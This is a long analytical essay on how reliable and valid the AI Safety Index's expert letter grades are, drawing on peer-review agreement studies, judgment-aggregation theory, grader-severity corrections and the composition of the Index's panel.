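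The applications in Pier's experiment were all of high quality. Erosheva and colleagues used real reviews from the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences to test how such a narrow range of quality affects measured agreement. Agreement was above 0.6 across the full range of proposals. When they looked only at a narrow band of quality, estimates of zero agreement became likely, especially among the best proposals. Such estimates can also arise by chance when each proposal has few reviewers.

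The reply explains why the figures are low, but they still matter. A funder choosing among twenty excellent proposals needs reviewers who can tell those twenty apart, and a high R across all submissions doesn't help with that. Similarly, the Index's graders may agree very well that Anthropic is ahead of DeepSeek and still be unable to put Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek in order.

By a rough calculation, grades are more reliable when the companies differ more. In winter 2025 the eight scores for Risk Assessment had a variance of 0.89. If the four graders' disagreement had a standard deviation of 0.6, it would account for 0.09 of this variance, leaving 0.80 for differences between companies. R is then 0.80/(0.80 + 0.36), or 0.69, twice the average for journals, and the average of the four grades has a reliability of 0.90. The scores for Current Harms had a variance of only 0.35. With three graders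 and the same assumed disagreement, R is about 0.39 and the reliability of the average is 0.66, because the companies are more alike in this domain. If the standard deviation were 0.9, the reliability of the average in Current Harms would drop to 0.23.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues found the same effect at four Norwegian research funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). Their main analysis used 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews they collected. At the Foundation Dam, reviewers' scores were on average 0.54 points from an application's mean score, on a scale from 1 to 7, which was the smallest disagreement of the four. But the foundation also had the lowest R, 0.18, because its applications received very similar scores. At the Kavli Trust, the average distance was 1.00, but R was higher, at 0.26. Judging the Index's reliability would therefore require knowing both how much graders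 disagree and how much the companies differ.

The studies together suggest a wide range for a panel's reliability:

| Evidence | R for one reviewer | 3 reviewers | 6 reviewers | 8 reviewers | Needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals (Bornmann and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 8 |
| Foundation Dam (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 14 |
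| NIH proposals (Forscher and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 36 |

The Index probably belongs near the top of this table, or above it, for judging whether the leading companies do better than the rest, and near the bottom for ranking companies with similar scores.

All these figures are predictions of what a second panel would do. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has tested this with real second panels. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Two committees choosing at random at the conference's overall acceptance rate, a little under a quarter, would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees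 disagreed on 23%, and about half of the list of accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee.

A yes-or-no decision makes disagreement look worse than a score does, because two committees that differ slightly about a borderline paper reach opposite verdicts. The cutoffs between the Index's letter grades have the same effect on a smaller scale.

### Asking narrower questions

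The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, avoids much of this disagreement by using yes-or-no questions instead of grades. Each of its 100 indicators is a question about whether a company discloses a particular fact, such as where its training data came from, and the company's score is the number of yeses. The December 2025 edition kept this format and covered 13 companies.

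For the first edition, in 2023, two researchers scored each of ten companies separately. They agreed on about 85% of the 1,000 answers and settled the rest by discussion. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Companies met about 37% of the indicators on average, and two people answering yes at random at that rate would agree on 53% of the answers. The researchers therefore achieved (85 − 53)/(100 − 53), or about 0.68, of the agreement possible beyond chance. This measure is called Cohen's kappa. Bornmann and colleagues found that it averaged 0.17 for journal reviewers.

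Adding up many small judgments also makes the total more stable. The researchers disagreed on about 15% of the answers, which is what we would expect if each independently got 8% wrong. At that error rate, one researcher's total over 100 answers would have a standard deviation of only 2.7 points. An Index grader reads several pages about a company's safety framework and gives a single letter grade, so one mistaken impression can affect the grade for the whole domain.

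Some of the AI Safety Index's own indicators would suit the yes-or-no format. Two people can easily agree on whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or answered the institute's survey. They will find it harder to agree on whether its tests for biological risks are any good. If scorers asked instead whether the company publishes its test results, they would agree more often, but they would no longer be measuring the quality of the tests. A company could then earn full marks by publishing the results of tests that are too easy to reveal any danger.

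### Why agreement is not validity

If errors are random, the correlation between a panel's average and the true quality can't exceed the square root of the average's reliability. With a reliability of 0.61 the limit is 0.78, and with 0.20 it is 0.45. So if a panel's members can't agree, their average can't track actual safety closely, however expert they are.

High reliability does not show that a grade is accurate. When graders make the same mistake about a company because they all read the same sheets, the intraclass correlation counts that mistake as a real difference between companies. Suppose that true quality and each grader's error both have a standard deviation of 0.8, and that any two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.3. The average of seven graders would then have a reliability of 0.93, but only 71% of its variation would come from true quality. Adding more graders would push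 reliability towards 1, but that share would never exceed 77%.

Safety benchmarks, the standard tests in Current Harms, are a likely source of such mistakes. Every grader sees the same benchmark scores, so the graders can easily agree about them. But a reviewer for the winter 2025 edition warned the Future of Life Institute that the results are narrow and sometimes gamed, and may not reflect real-world risk. If a company has trained its model to do well on the benchmarks, the whole panel may agree on a grade that is too high.

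Disagreement can be a sign that graders are drawing on different knowledge. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that reviewers who agree very closely may be too alike to notice what the others have missed. If a lawyer gives a company a D for its whistleblowing policy and an engineer gives it a B for its monitoring of models, their average may be closer to the truth than a B from two engineers. The two engineers would still score higher on any test of reliability, because they agree.

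To find out whether grades are valid, we have to compare them with something outside the panel. Danielle Li and Leila Agha did this for American health research, in a study that Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents for students. They followed more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 and found that projects with better review scores produced better results, measured by publications, citations and patents. So the reviewers' scores contained some information about quality, despite the low agreement in the experiments.

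When Cortes and Lawrence returned to the 2014 NeurIPS papers seven years later, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among the accepted papers. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, the correlation was positive. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones.

A similar test of the AI Safety Index would compare grades with later harm. It would include only nine companies, and the most serious harms the Index covers have not happened. Lesser incidents are more common, but a count of them would be misleading if the more open companies reported more of their own failures.

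## Should graders judge only the domains they know?

Larger panels are more reliable, so leaving a grader out of a domain loses some reliability even if she knows little about it. Restricting a domain to specialists helps only if they are accurate enough to make up for the smaller panel.

### Specialists and numbers

If three specialists each have probability p of correctly answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's safety framework obliges it to stop training at a stated danger threshold, a majority of them is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.75 that is 84%. Seven generalists who are each right 65% of the time reach a correct majority 80% of the time, so the specialists do better. But if the specialists are each right only 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time and the generalists do better. The two panels are equally good when each specialist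 is right about 71% of the time.

A panel of three specialists and four generalists can let all seven vote. If each specialist is right 75% of the time and each generalist 65%, the majority is right 87% of the time. Weighting each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the grader's accuracy, adds less than half a percentage point. The generalists' votes help as long as each of them is right more than about 62% of the time. At 60%, they outvote the specialists too often, and the panel of seven (83%) does slightly worse than the three specialists alone.

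These figures assume that graders make their mistakes independently. Adding graders helps less when they share errors. Suppose a specialist's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 and a generalist's have the 0.8 used earlier. If the errors are independent, the average of seven generalists is more accurate than the average of three specialists, with a standard deviation of 0.30 against 0.35. If any two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the three specialists are more accurate, at 0.44 against 0.51. They lose this advantage if they all belong to one school of thought and the correlation between their errors is 0.6, which puts their average at 0.51 as well.

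### Dividing a judgment into parts

Some judgments depend on several others. Suppose a company would hold back a dangerous model only if its tests would detect the danger and its rules would then stop the release. Three graders might answer as follows:

| Grader | Tests would detect the danger | Rules would stop the release | Company would hold the model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
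| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each grader's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. The philosopher Christian List discusses this problem in *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005), using the example of a committee on air pollution. He and Philip Pettit had proved that no voting rule always avoids such contradictions if it accepts any consistent set of individual answers, counts everyone equally, treats every question alike and always gives an answer.

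The group can avoid this problem by voting only on the parts, which List calls premises, and deriving the conclusion from the results. In his *distributed premise-based procedure*, only a designated subgroup of specialists votes on each premise. In the example, experts on testing would decide the first question and experts on corporate rules the second. The procedure gives up both equal votes and equal treatment of questions.

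Voting on each premise separately helps because a person who is fairly good at judging each premise can be poor at judging the conclusion. Suppose both premises are true and seven generalists each have a 65% chance of judging either one correctly. On average, only 42% of them will get both right and so reach the correct conclusion. A majority vote on the conclusion is then right 33% of the time, and adding more people makes it less accurate. If the seven vote on each premise separately, the majority is right about both 64% of the time. If three specialists vote on the first premise and three others vote on the second, the majorities are right about both 71% of the time when each specialist is right 75% of the time, and 61% of the time when each is right 70% of the time.

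Voting on the conclusion is less likely to clear a company that should fail. If one of the two premises is false, the seven generalists wrongly clear the company 5% of the time when they vote on the conclusion and 16% of the time when they vote on the premises. The specialists at 75% wrongly clear it 13% of the time. A panel that considers clearing an unsafe company much worse than failing a safe one might therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion.

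List also works out how much specialising has to improve people's accuracy before dividing a group pays off. These are his thresholds for groups of about 50:

| Accuracy when everyone judges everything | Needed with 2 subgroups | With 3 | With 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.9% |
| 60% | 63.9% | 66.8% | 69.2% |
| 75% | 83.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% |

The first row follows from a short calculation. If n people are each right with probability r, correct votes outnumber wrong ones by n(2r − 1) on average. When r is close to one half, the standard deviation of that lead is about √n, so the majority's accuracy depends on (2r − 1)√n. Splitting the group into k equal parts divides n by k, so the specialists' margin above one half must grow by a factor of √k to keep the majority as accurate. With two subgroups, a margin of 2 percentage points must become about 2.8.

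List concludes that small gains usually suffice, but the lower rows show that the gains must be larger when people are already accurate. The same is true of small panels, where three specialists need about 64% accuracy to match seven generalists with 60% accuracy, and 84% to match seven with 75%. Specialising may raise accuracy simply because a grader with two domains has time to read the evidence for each more carefully than a grader with six.

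The AI Safety Index already resembles List's procedure, because parts of the panel grade the domains and a formula combines the results. But the overall grade does not follow logically from the domain grades, because averaging them is only one possible rule. List also warns that the result can depend on who counts as a specialist. In the table above, the company fails if A decides about the tests and B about the rules, but passes if C replaces B.

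### Choosing what to grade

Letting graders choose their own domains is an easy way to match them to what they know. The reports on the Index describe the domains as assigned, but the Future of Life Institute wrote on its web page for the summer 2025 edition that experts "were invited to score domains relevant to their area of expertise", so they may have been free to decline.

Graders may choose a domain for reasons other than knowledge. Someone who worries a lot about losing control of AI is more likely to volunteer for Existential Safety than someone who considers the danger remote, and will probably grade it more harshly. The missing grades would then have come disproportionately from people who worry less, so the domain's average would be lower than if the whole panel had graded it.

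An invented example shows which comparisons this distorts. Two companies, X and Y, are equally good in two domains. X deserves 2.7 in both, and Y deserves 1.7. Ada grades 0.7 points too low, Ben grades correctly and Dee grades 0.3 points too high. Ada chooses Existential Safety, Dee chooses Governance, and Ben does both:

| Grader | Governance: X | Governance: Y | Existential Safety: X | Existential Safety: Y |
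|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | – | – | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Dee | 3.0 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Average | 2.85 | 1.85 | 2.35 | 1.35 |

Ada's severity lowers both companies' scores equally, so X still leads Y by one point in each domain, as it should. But both companies appear half a point worse at Existential Safety than at Governance, which is false. If Dee replaces Ada in the next edition, both companies' Existential Safety scores will rise by half a point even though neither company has changed anything.

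Even the ranking can be trusted only if the same people grade every company. If Ada did not grade Y, Y's average for Existential Safety would rise to 1.7 and X's lead would shrink to 0.65.

### Is existential safety really the weakest domain?

The Future of Life Institute called Existential Safety the industry's weakest domain in 2026. Differences in how severely graders mark can distort such comparisons, but the gap is large. If we convert the three leading companies' letter grades to numbers, they average 1.2 in Existential Safety and at least 2.2 in every other domain.

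A gap this large is unlikely to have arisen because stricter graders chose to mark Existential Safety. In winter 2025, the three leaders averaged 1.0 in Existential Safety and 2.3 in Safety Frameworks. The published averages imply that at least six of the eight graders marked each domain, so at least four marked both. Suppose six marked each domain, four marked both, and each grader was equally strict in both. To produce the whole gap of 1.3, the two who marked only Existential Safety would have had to be, on average, 3.9 points stricter than the two who marked only Safety Frameworks, on a 4.3-point scale.

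But graders can also be stricter in one domain than in another. Hesselberg and colleagues, borrowing terms from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, call a judge's steady harshness or leniency *level noise* and harshness that depends on the case *pattern noise*. If most of the panel demands more of a plan to control superintelligence than of a whistleblowing policy, using the same graders in both domains does not correct for that. Existential Safety is the domain where companies fall furthest short of what the panel asks, but the panel may also ask more of them there.

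Changes between editions are harder to interpret because they are smaller. The best grade in Existential Safety rose from a D in winter 2025 to a D+ in July 2026. Between those editions, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel and Robert Trager joined. If one of a domain's six graders is replaced by someone 0.9 points more lenient, every company's average rises by 0.15 points, which can be enough to raise its grade.

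### Are specialists harsher?

Specialists might grade a domain differently because of what they know, even if none of them chose it out of worry. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this at an American medical school in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They recruited 142 of its researchers, some who worked on endocrine disease and some with no connection to it. Each scored 15 of 150 short research proposals on the subject. The team assigned the proposals at random and hid the names of applicants and evaluators from each other. They measured how close an evaluator's work was to a proposal by comparing the keywords librarians had given the evaluator's publications with the proposal's keywords.

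Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. After adjusting for each proposal's quality and each evaluator's severity, the proposals closest to an evaluator's work scored 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones on a scale from 1 to 10. If only the closest experts had done the scoring, the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking.

If expertise only reduced random error, experts' scores would have been less scattered than other reviewers' but had the same average. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more in a proposal, and that most of the extra things they notice are flaws. Seeing why a proposal might not work often takes specialist knowledge, while anyone can see its promise. The same probably applies to AI companies. Anyone can see that a system card describes thirty tests, but it takes a specialist to notice that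 none of them would catch a model that hides what it can do.

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, also found that more expert reviewers scored more harshly, this time in ordinary grant reviews where reviewers knew who the applicants were. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications, in which reviewers had rated their own expertise. The most expert reviewers' scores were 0.84 points harsher than the least expert reviewers' on a five-point scale. However, reviewers had chosen whether to review an application after seeing its title, its abstract and the lead applicant's name, and about 90% placed themselves in the top two of the five levels of expertise, so the study provides little evidence about real outsiders. Expertise also explained only 2–3% of the variation in scores, so it was a minor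 cause of disagreement.

Experts also agreed with each other no more than other reviewers did. When Gallo and colleagues divided pairs of reviewers by their average expertise, the more expert pairs differed by 1.09 points on the weaker applications and the less expert pairs by 0.95. In the Norwegian data, reviewers hand-picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted they would agree more. A panel of specialists may therefore look less reliable than one of generalists.

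None of these three studies could check scores against the true quality of the proposals, so the experts' harshness might reflect better judgment or just a habit of finding fault. Danielle Li's 2017 study of NIH grant committees did use a measure of quality. As Gallo and colleagues summarise it, applicants were more likely to win funding when committee members had cited their work, which is the opposite of harshness towards one's own field. Some of this may be favouritism, but knowing the applicants' work also gave members better information, and using it raised the correlation between funding decisions and quality by 30%. Excluding everyone with a connection would have removed some bias, but the loss of information would have done more harm.

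The NIH result probably differs from Boudreau's because his evaluators saw only the ideas, while NIH committees knew whose ideas they were. Index graders know which company they are grading, so both effects could occur. A specialist may spot more flaws in a company's tests and also give the company the benefit of the doubt because she respects its researchers.

If specialists grade their own field more harshly, domains could also look different when they are not. The 2026 panel has several specialists in alignment but apparently none in biology or cybersecurity, so this harshness would lower Existential Safety relative to Risk Assessment. The 0.86-point effect in Boudreau's experiment was about half the standard deviation of scores after allowing for proposals and evaluators. Half of the 0.6-point standard deviation assumed earlier for Index graders suggests an effect of roughly 0.3 points,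 or one letter step. That is much less than the one-point gap between Existential Safety and the next-weakest domains, but more than enough to reorder domains with similar scores.

### Making domains comparable

The simplest remedy is for the organiser to assign the domains, which requires no overlap between graders and prevents people from choosing the domain that worries them most. If several people are qualified for a domain, the organiser can pick among them at random, so that any difference in strictness between domains is accidental. With three to six people per domain, accidental differences can still be large. In Boudreau's experiment, differences between evaluators explained 19% of the variation in scores, and differences between proposals explained 26%. Some of each figure is due to chance, but the 19% suggests that evaluators' severity typically varied by about one point on the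 ten-point scale.

Having some people grade every domain makes it possible to measure how severe each grader is. In the invented table, Ben grades every domain. Ada's grades are 0.7 below his on the companies they both graded, and Dee's are 0.3 above his. Correcting both to Ben's standard gives X 2.7 and Y 1.7 in each domain, which removes the false difference.

One such person is enough only if grades contain no other errors. If each grade also has a random error of 0.6, the difference between two people's grades for one company has an error of 0.85. Averaging over the nine companies in one domain reduces this to 0.28, which is about as large as the severity the organiser is trying to measure. Two graders would need to share four domains to reduce it to 0.14. Two or three people who cover all six domains would be much better than one, partly because the correction would no longer depend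 on one person's quirks.

Shared test cases can also show how strict each grader is, with less reading. Every grader marks the same few dossiers, perhaps of invented companies, in addition to her own domains. The error in a grader's estimated severity is about 0.3 with four dossiers and about 0.15 with sixteen. The dossiers would have to cover several domains, because people can be strict in one and lenient in another. Shared cases would be most useful for comparing editions. If each new panel regraded some of the previous edition's evidence with the company names removed, the institute could see how much of a change in scores came from the graders.

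A statistical model can combine all the overlap in a panel. The linear version uses the earlier formula for a grade (quality minus severity plus error) and finds the quality and severity values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. For this to work, a chain of shared grades must link every grader to every other. Ada and Dee never grade the same thing, but Ben links them. Without Ben, Ada's low grades could mean either that she is strict or that both companies are bad at Existential Safety, and no calculation could tell which.

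Boudreau and colleagues used a model of this kind, with an added term for distance. They split the proposals into ten blocks of 15, and each evaluator scored only one block, so no chain linked the blocks. Random assignment made up for this, because with about 14 evaluators per block, one group was unlikely to be much stricter than another. The Index has too few graders to rely on random assignment.

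If the inferred numbers of graders are right, the winter 2025 edition produced about 232 grades, from which a linear model would estimate 48 company scores and seven differences in severity. As long as the graders were linked, the estimate of each grader's severity would have an error of little more than 0.1, which is precise enough to be useful. Summer 2025 produced only about 84 grades, so the error would be at least 0.2. The institute could correct for severity without publishing individual grades.

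A many-facet Rasch model, which the American statistician John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s from the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, avoids treating letters as evenly spaced numbers. For each pair of neighbouring grades,

log(chance of the higher grade / chance of the lower grade) = quality − severity − threshold

where the threshold is how hard it is to get from the lower grade to the higher one. This suits a scale that ends at F. A strict grader can't go below F, so in a domain where most companies fail, a linear model underestimates how strict she is. The Rasch model needs the same chain of shared grades and more data, because thirteen letters require twelve thresholds. With a couple of hundred grades, the organisers would probably have to merge the rarest letters.

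Any of these corrections can also discard a specialist's knowledge. If she grades 0.5 lower than everyone else because she alone saw that the tests were worthless, the model will treat her as strict and add the 0.5 back. Organisers can check for this by comparing her grades in her own domain with her grades elsewhere. If she is half a point low everywhere, she is probably strict, but if she is low only in her own domain, the other graders should hear her reasons before anyone adjusts her grades. This check only works if specialists also grade some domains outside their own.

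## How does the choice of panel members shift the verdict?

Correcting for severity makes graders comparable with one another, but it can't remove a leaning that the whole panel shares. That leaning depends on who is on the panel. Eleven people have graded companies for the AI Safety Index since 2024, and four of them have served on every panel:

| Grader | Field | Editions | Reason given for leaving |
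|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Computer science, control of AI | All four | |
| David Krueger | Alignment, existential risk | All four | |
| Tegan Maharaj | Responsible AI, ecological risk | All four | |
| Sneha Revanur | Youth advocacy for AI regulation | All four | |
| Jessica Newman | AI governance and standards | Dec 2024 to Dec 2025 | None |
| Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning | Dec 2024 | Other commitments |
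| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | AI ethics | Dec 2024 | Family emergency |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Alignment | Jul and Dec 2025 | None |
| Sharon Li | Reliable machine learning | Dec 2025, Jul 2026 | |
| Yi Zeng | AI safety and governance in China | Dec 2025, Jul 2026 | |
| Robert Trager | International governance | Jul 2026 | |

### Why a score changes between editions

A company's score can change because the company behaved differently, the institute changed the indicators, or different people did the grading, and the published scores don't separate these causes.

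In summer 2025, for example, the lobbying indicator counted towards Governance & Accountability and lowered the grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute moved it to Information Sharing in the winter edition. The governance grades of those three companies then rose (OpenAI's went from C− to C+), while those of the other four fell (Anthropic's went from A− to B−). Moving the indicator probably explains a good part of this pattern, though some practices had also changed. Google DeepMind, for instance, had shared details of its whistleblowing policy.

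Risk Assessment kept the same six indicators in both editions, yet every company's score rose:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | 3.18 | +0.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.20 | 3.00 | +0.80 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.80 | 2.68 | +0.88 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 1.18 | +0.18 |
| Z.ai | 0.35 | 1.50 | +1.15 |
| xAI | 0.00 | 1.18 | +1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

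xAI and Z.ai had disclosed more about their testing, which explains some of their gains. Anthropic is harder to explain. The summer panel praised it as the only company to have run a human uplift trial, and the winter edition criticised it for not running one on its newer model, but its score still rose by 0.68. A change of graders is a likely cause. This domain probably had only two graders in summer but at least four in winter. If the two summer graders kept their standards and two newcomers joined them, the newcomers would have had to grade 1.7 points higher to produce the whole average rise of 0.84. That is a lot, so the companies probably did improve somewhat as well. In July 2026, after two graders had left, six of the eight companies' grades in this domain fell.

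The institute could separate these causes by recalculating scores with only the graders who served in both editions. Comparing each grader with herself removes the effect of how harshly she grades, as long as that hasn't changed. Suppose two graders give a company an F and a D−, which average 0.35. In the next edition they give it a D− and a D, and two newcomers give it a C and a C−. The published average rises to 1.35, but the continuing graders' average rises only to 0.85, so the newcomers account for half of the published increase.

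To measure the effect of the new indicators, the continuing graders would also grade the new evidence against the old indicators. If they gave an F and a D, averaging 0.50, then 0.15 of the rise would come from the company's practices and 0.35 from the change in indicators. All six graders from summer 2025 served again that winter, so the institute already has the grades for the simpler comparison. But in domains with only two summer graders, the result would depend on those two people.

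### Why outlook matters more than numbers

Graders who share assumptions tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove errors that are correlated. An identity that the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem shows how much disagreement contributes:

(average grade − truth)² = average of (grade − truth)² − average of (grade − average grade)²

The left side is the panel's squared error, and the right side is the members' average squared error minus the variance of their grades. The equation follows from writing each member's error as (grade − average grade) + (average grade − truth), squaring it, and averaging over the panel. The cross-term vanishes because the differences from the average sum to zero.

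Suppose a company deserves a 2.0. Here are two panels of three:

| Panel | Grades | Average | Members' squared error | Variance | Panel's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1.0, 2.0, 2.7 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Like-minded | 1.3, 1.3, 1.7 | 1.43 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The like-minded graders are individually more accurate, but they are all too harsh, so their average is off by 0.57, compared with 0.10 for the mixed panel.

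Under the identity, more disagreement can still make the panel's average less accurate. If a fourth member joins the mixed panel and gives the company an A+ (4.3), the variance triples to 1.45. But the members' average squared error rises even more, to 1.70, and the panel's average ends up half a point too high. Diversity helps when the errors it adds are in the opposite direction and not much larger than the existing ones.

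Lu Hong and Page made the bolder claim in 2004 that a random group of diverse problem solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones. In their model, solvers take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. The best solvers tend to search in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion. It assumes that somebody in the pool can improve any imperfect solution, so a large enough random group always succeeds. The group of "best" solvers ends up as copies of a single solver, who is assumed to get stuck sometimes.

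The theorem is therefore weak evidence for choosing diverse panellists over able ones. It also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when they see it, but graders have no such way to tell whether a company deserves a C or a D.

### How AI experts differ

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about 10% of those contacted. Their answers formed two clusters. In one, people see AI as a tool that humans can control. In the other, they expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), differed sharply by occupation:

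| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are consistent with a group of only seven people, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though its direction is unsurprising.

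Many respondents also didn't know the safety literature. 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Similarly, 58% had at most heard of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. People who knew instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a weak correlation of −0.23). The most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

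Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Worry could also lead people to read more about safety. A larger survey gives some reason to doubt Field's explanation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was also 5% among those who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

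*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, though the results seem different, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. AI Impacts criticises the newer survey for its response rate of about 4%, against 15% for its own. Both surveys predate the rapid advances of 2026, which may have changed many minds.

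Researchers with different concerns also rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to assign 6,442 conference papers and their authors to two fields, AI safety (control and extreme risks) and AI ethics (fairness and present harms). They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field.

### What happens when a panel comes from one camp

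Suppose graders from one camp mark Existential Safety 0.5 points too low, graders from the other mark it 0.5 too high, and each grader also has an independent error of 0.6. Seven graders from the same camp will typically miss the truth by 0.55, while two graders, one from each camp, will typically miss it by 0.42.

This assumes that the truth lies halfway between the camps. If instead one camp is right and the other is one point too lenient, seven graders from the right camp miss by 0.23, while the mixed pair misses by 0.66. But organisers usually don't know which camp is right. If each camp is equally likely to be right, eight graders from one camp have a typical error of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for four from each.

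The Index's panel members have different concerns. Maharaj works on ecological risk, Revanur's organisation campaigns on algorithmic bias, and one winter grader complained that no company assesses the environmental harm its systems cause. But many members have close ties to one another and to research on extreme risks. Bengio, Krueger, Maharaj and Russell, four of the first seven graders, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Bengio, Maharaj and Russell also sit with the institute's president, Max Tegmark, on the 14-member steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). These ties make the members' errors less likely to be independent, though they don't make the judgments wrong.

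A panel's level of worry could affect the ranking as well as the grades, because the Index rewards companies whose leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. The 2026 edition criticised Mistral's leaders for consistently playing down such risks, and a panel that shared the leaders' view might have marked the company less severely.

If randomly chosen machine-learning professors replaced the panel, many of them would know little about some of the research they had to grade. Scalable oversight is one of the research areas the Index grades, and 63% of the academics in Field's sample had at most heard of it. People who know the safety literature well often worry about extreme risks, so it is hard to assemble a knowledgeable panel that doesn't lean that way. The best candidates for balancing the panel are specialists who know the arguments about these risks and reject some of them.

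An open call for volunteers won't necessarily find such people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 specialists through invitations, referrals and a public form. They warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

### Regional knowledge

In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute admitted that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek. The method rewards self-governance and public disclosure, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and language barriers may have affected how staff handled Chinese-language documents.

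For the winter edition, the institute added its notes on Chinese regulation and recruited Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Z.ai's overall score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02. The five Western companies' scores changed by between −0.06 and +0.32. The earlier method may have been unfair to Chinese companies, but the panel had also grown and some indicators had changed, which could also explain the difference.

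The gains did not last into July 2026, when Z.ai fell to 0.88 and DeepSeek to 0.47, even though Zeng was still on the panel and the notes were still in the sheets. The winter graders had praised Chinese companies for legally required watermarks. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported the criticism that leaving existential safety to government guidance was "complete passivity". Graders' knowledge of local rules may therefore help a company in one domain but not in another.

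The notes inform every grader, while Zeng's own knowledge affects only his grades, which make up perhaps a sixth of a domain's average. But graders may have questions the notes don't cover, and the notes leave out whatever their writers missed. Europe benefits less from both notes and graders' own knowledge. None of the seven graders' biographies in 2026 mentions a post at an institution in the European Union, where Mistral is based.

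### Experts with company ties

The institute chooses graders for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but it doesn't explain what counts as a conflict. It evidently accepts some ties to industry, since Kasirzadeh had been a visiting researcher at Google and Trager regularly advises industry leaders. A conflict also need not involve money. For example, an advocate for AI regulation who grades companies on their lobbying has already taken a position on the laws being lobbied over.

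Excluding everyone with company ties can make a panel less accurate. Suppose an outsider's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A former employee's error has a standard deviation of only 0.4 because she knows how the company runs its tests, but she grades the company 0.5 points too high on average. Her typical error, including this bias, is 0.64 points, so she is still more accurate than the outsider. She would be less accurate than the outsider if her bias exceeded about 0.7 points.

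On a panel of seven, replacing one outsider with her would reduce the typical error only from 0.30 to 0.29, and the company's rivals would have good reason to dispute the grade. The case for including insiders is stronger in science funding, where Danielle Li found that the benefit of reviewers' knowledge of related work outweighed the harm from their bias, though those reviewers did not hold shares in the applicants.

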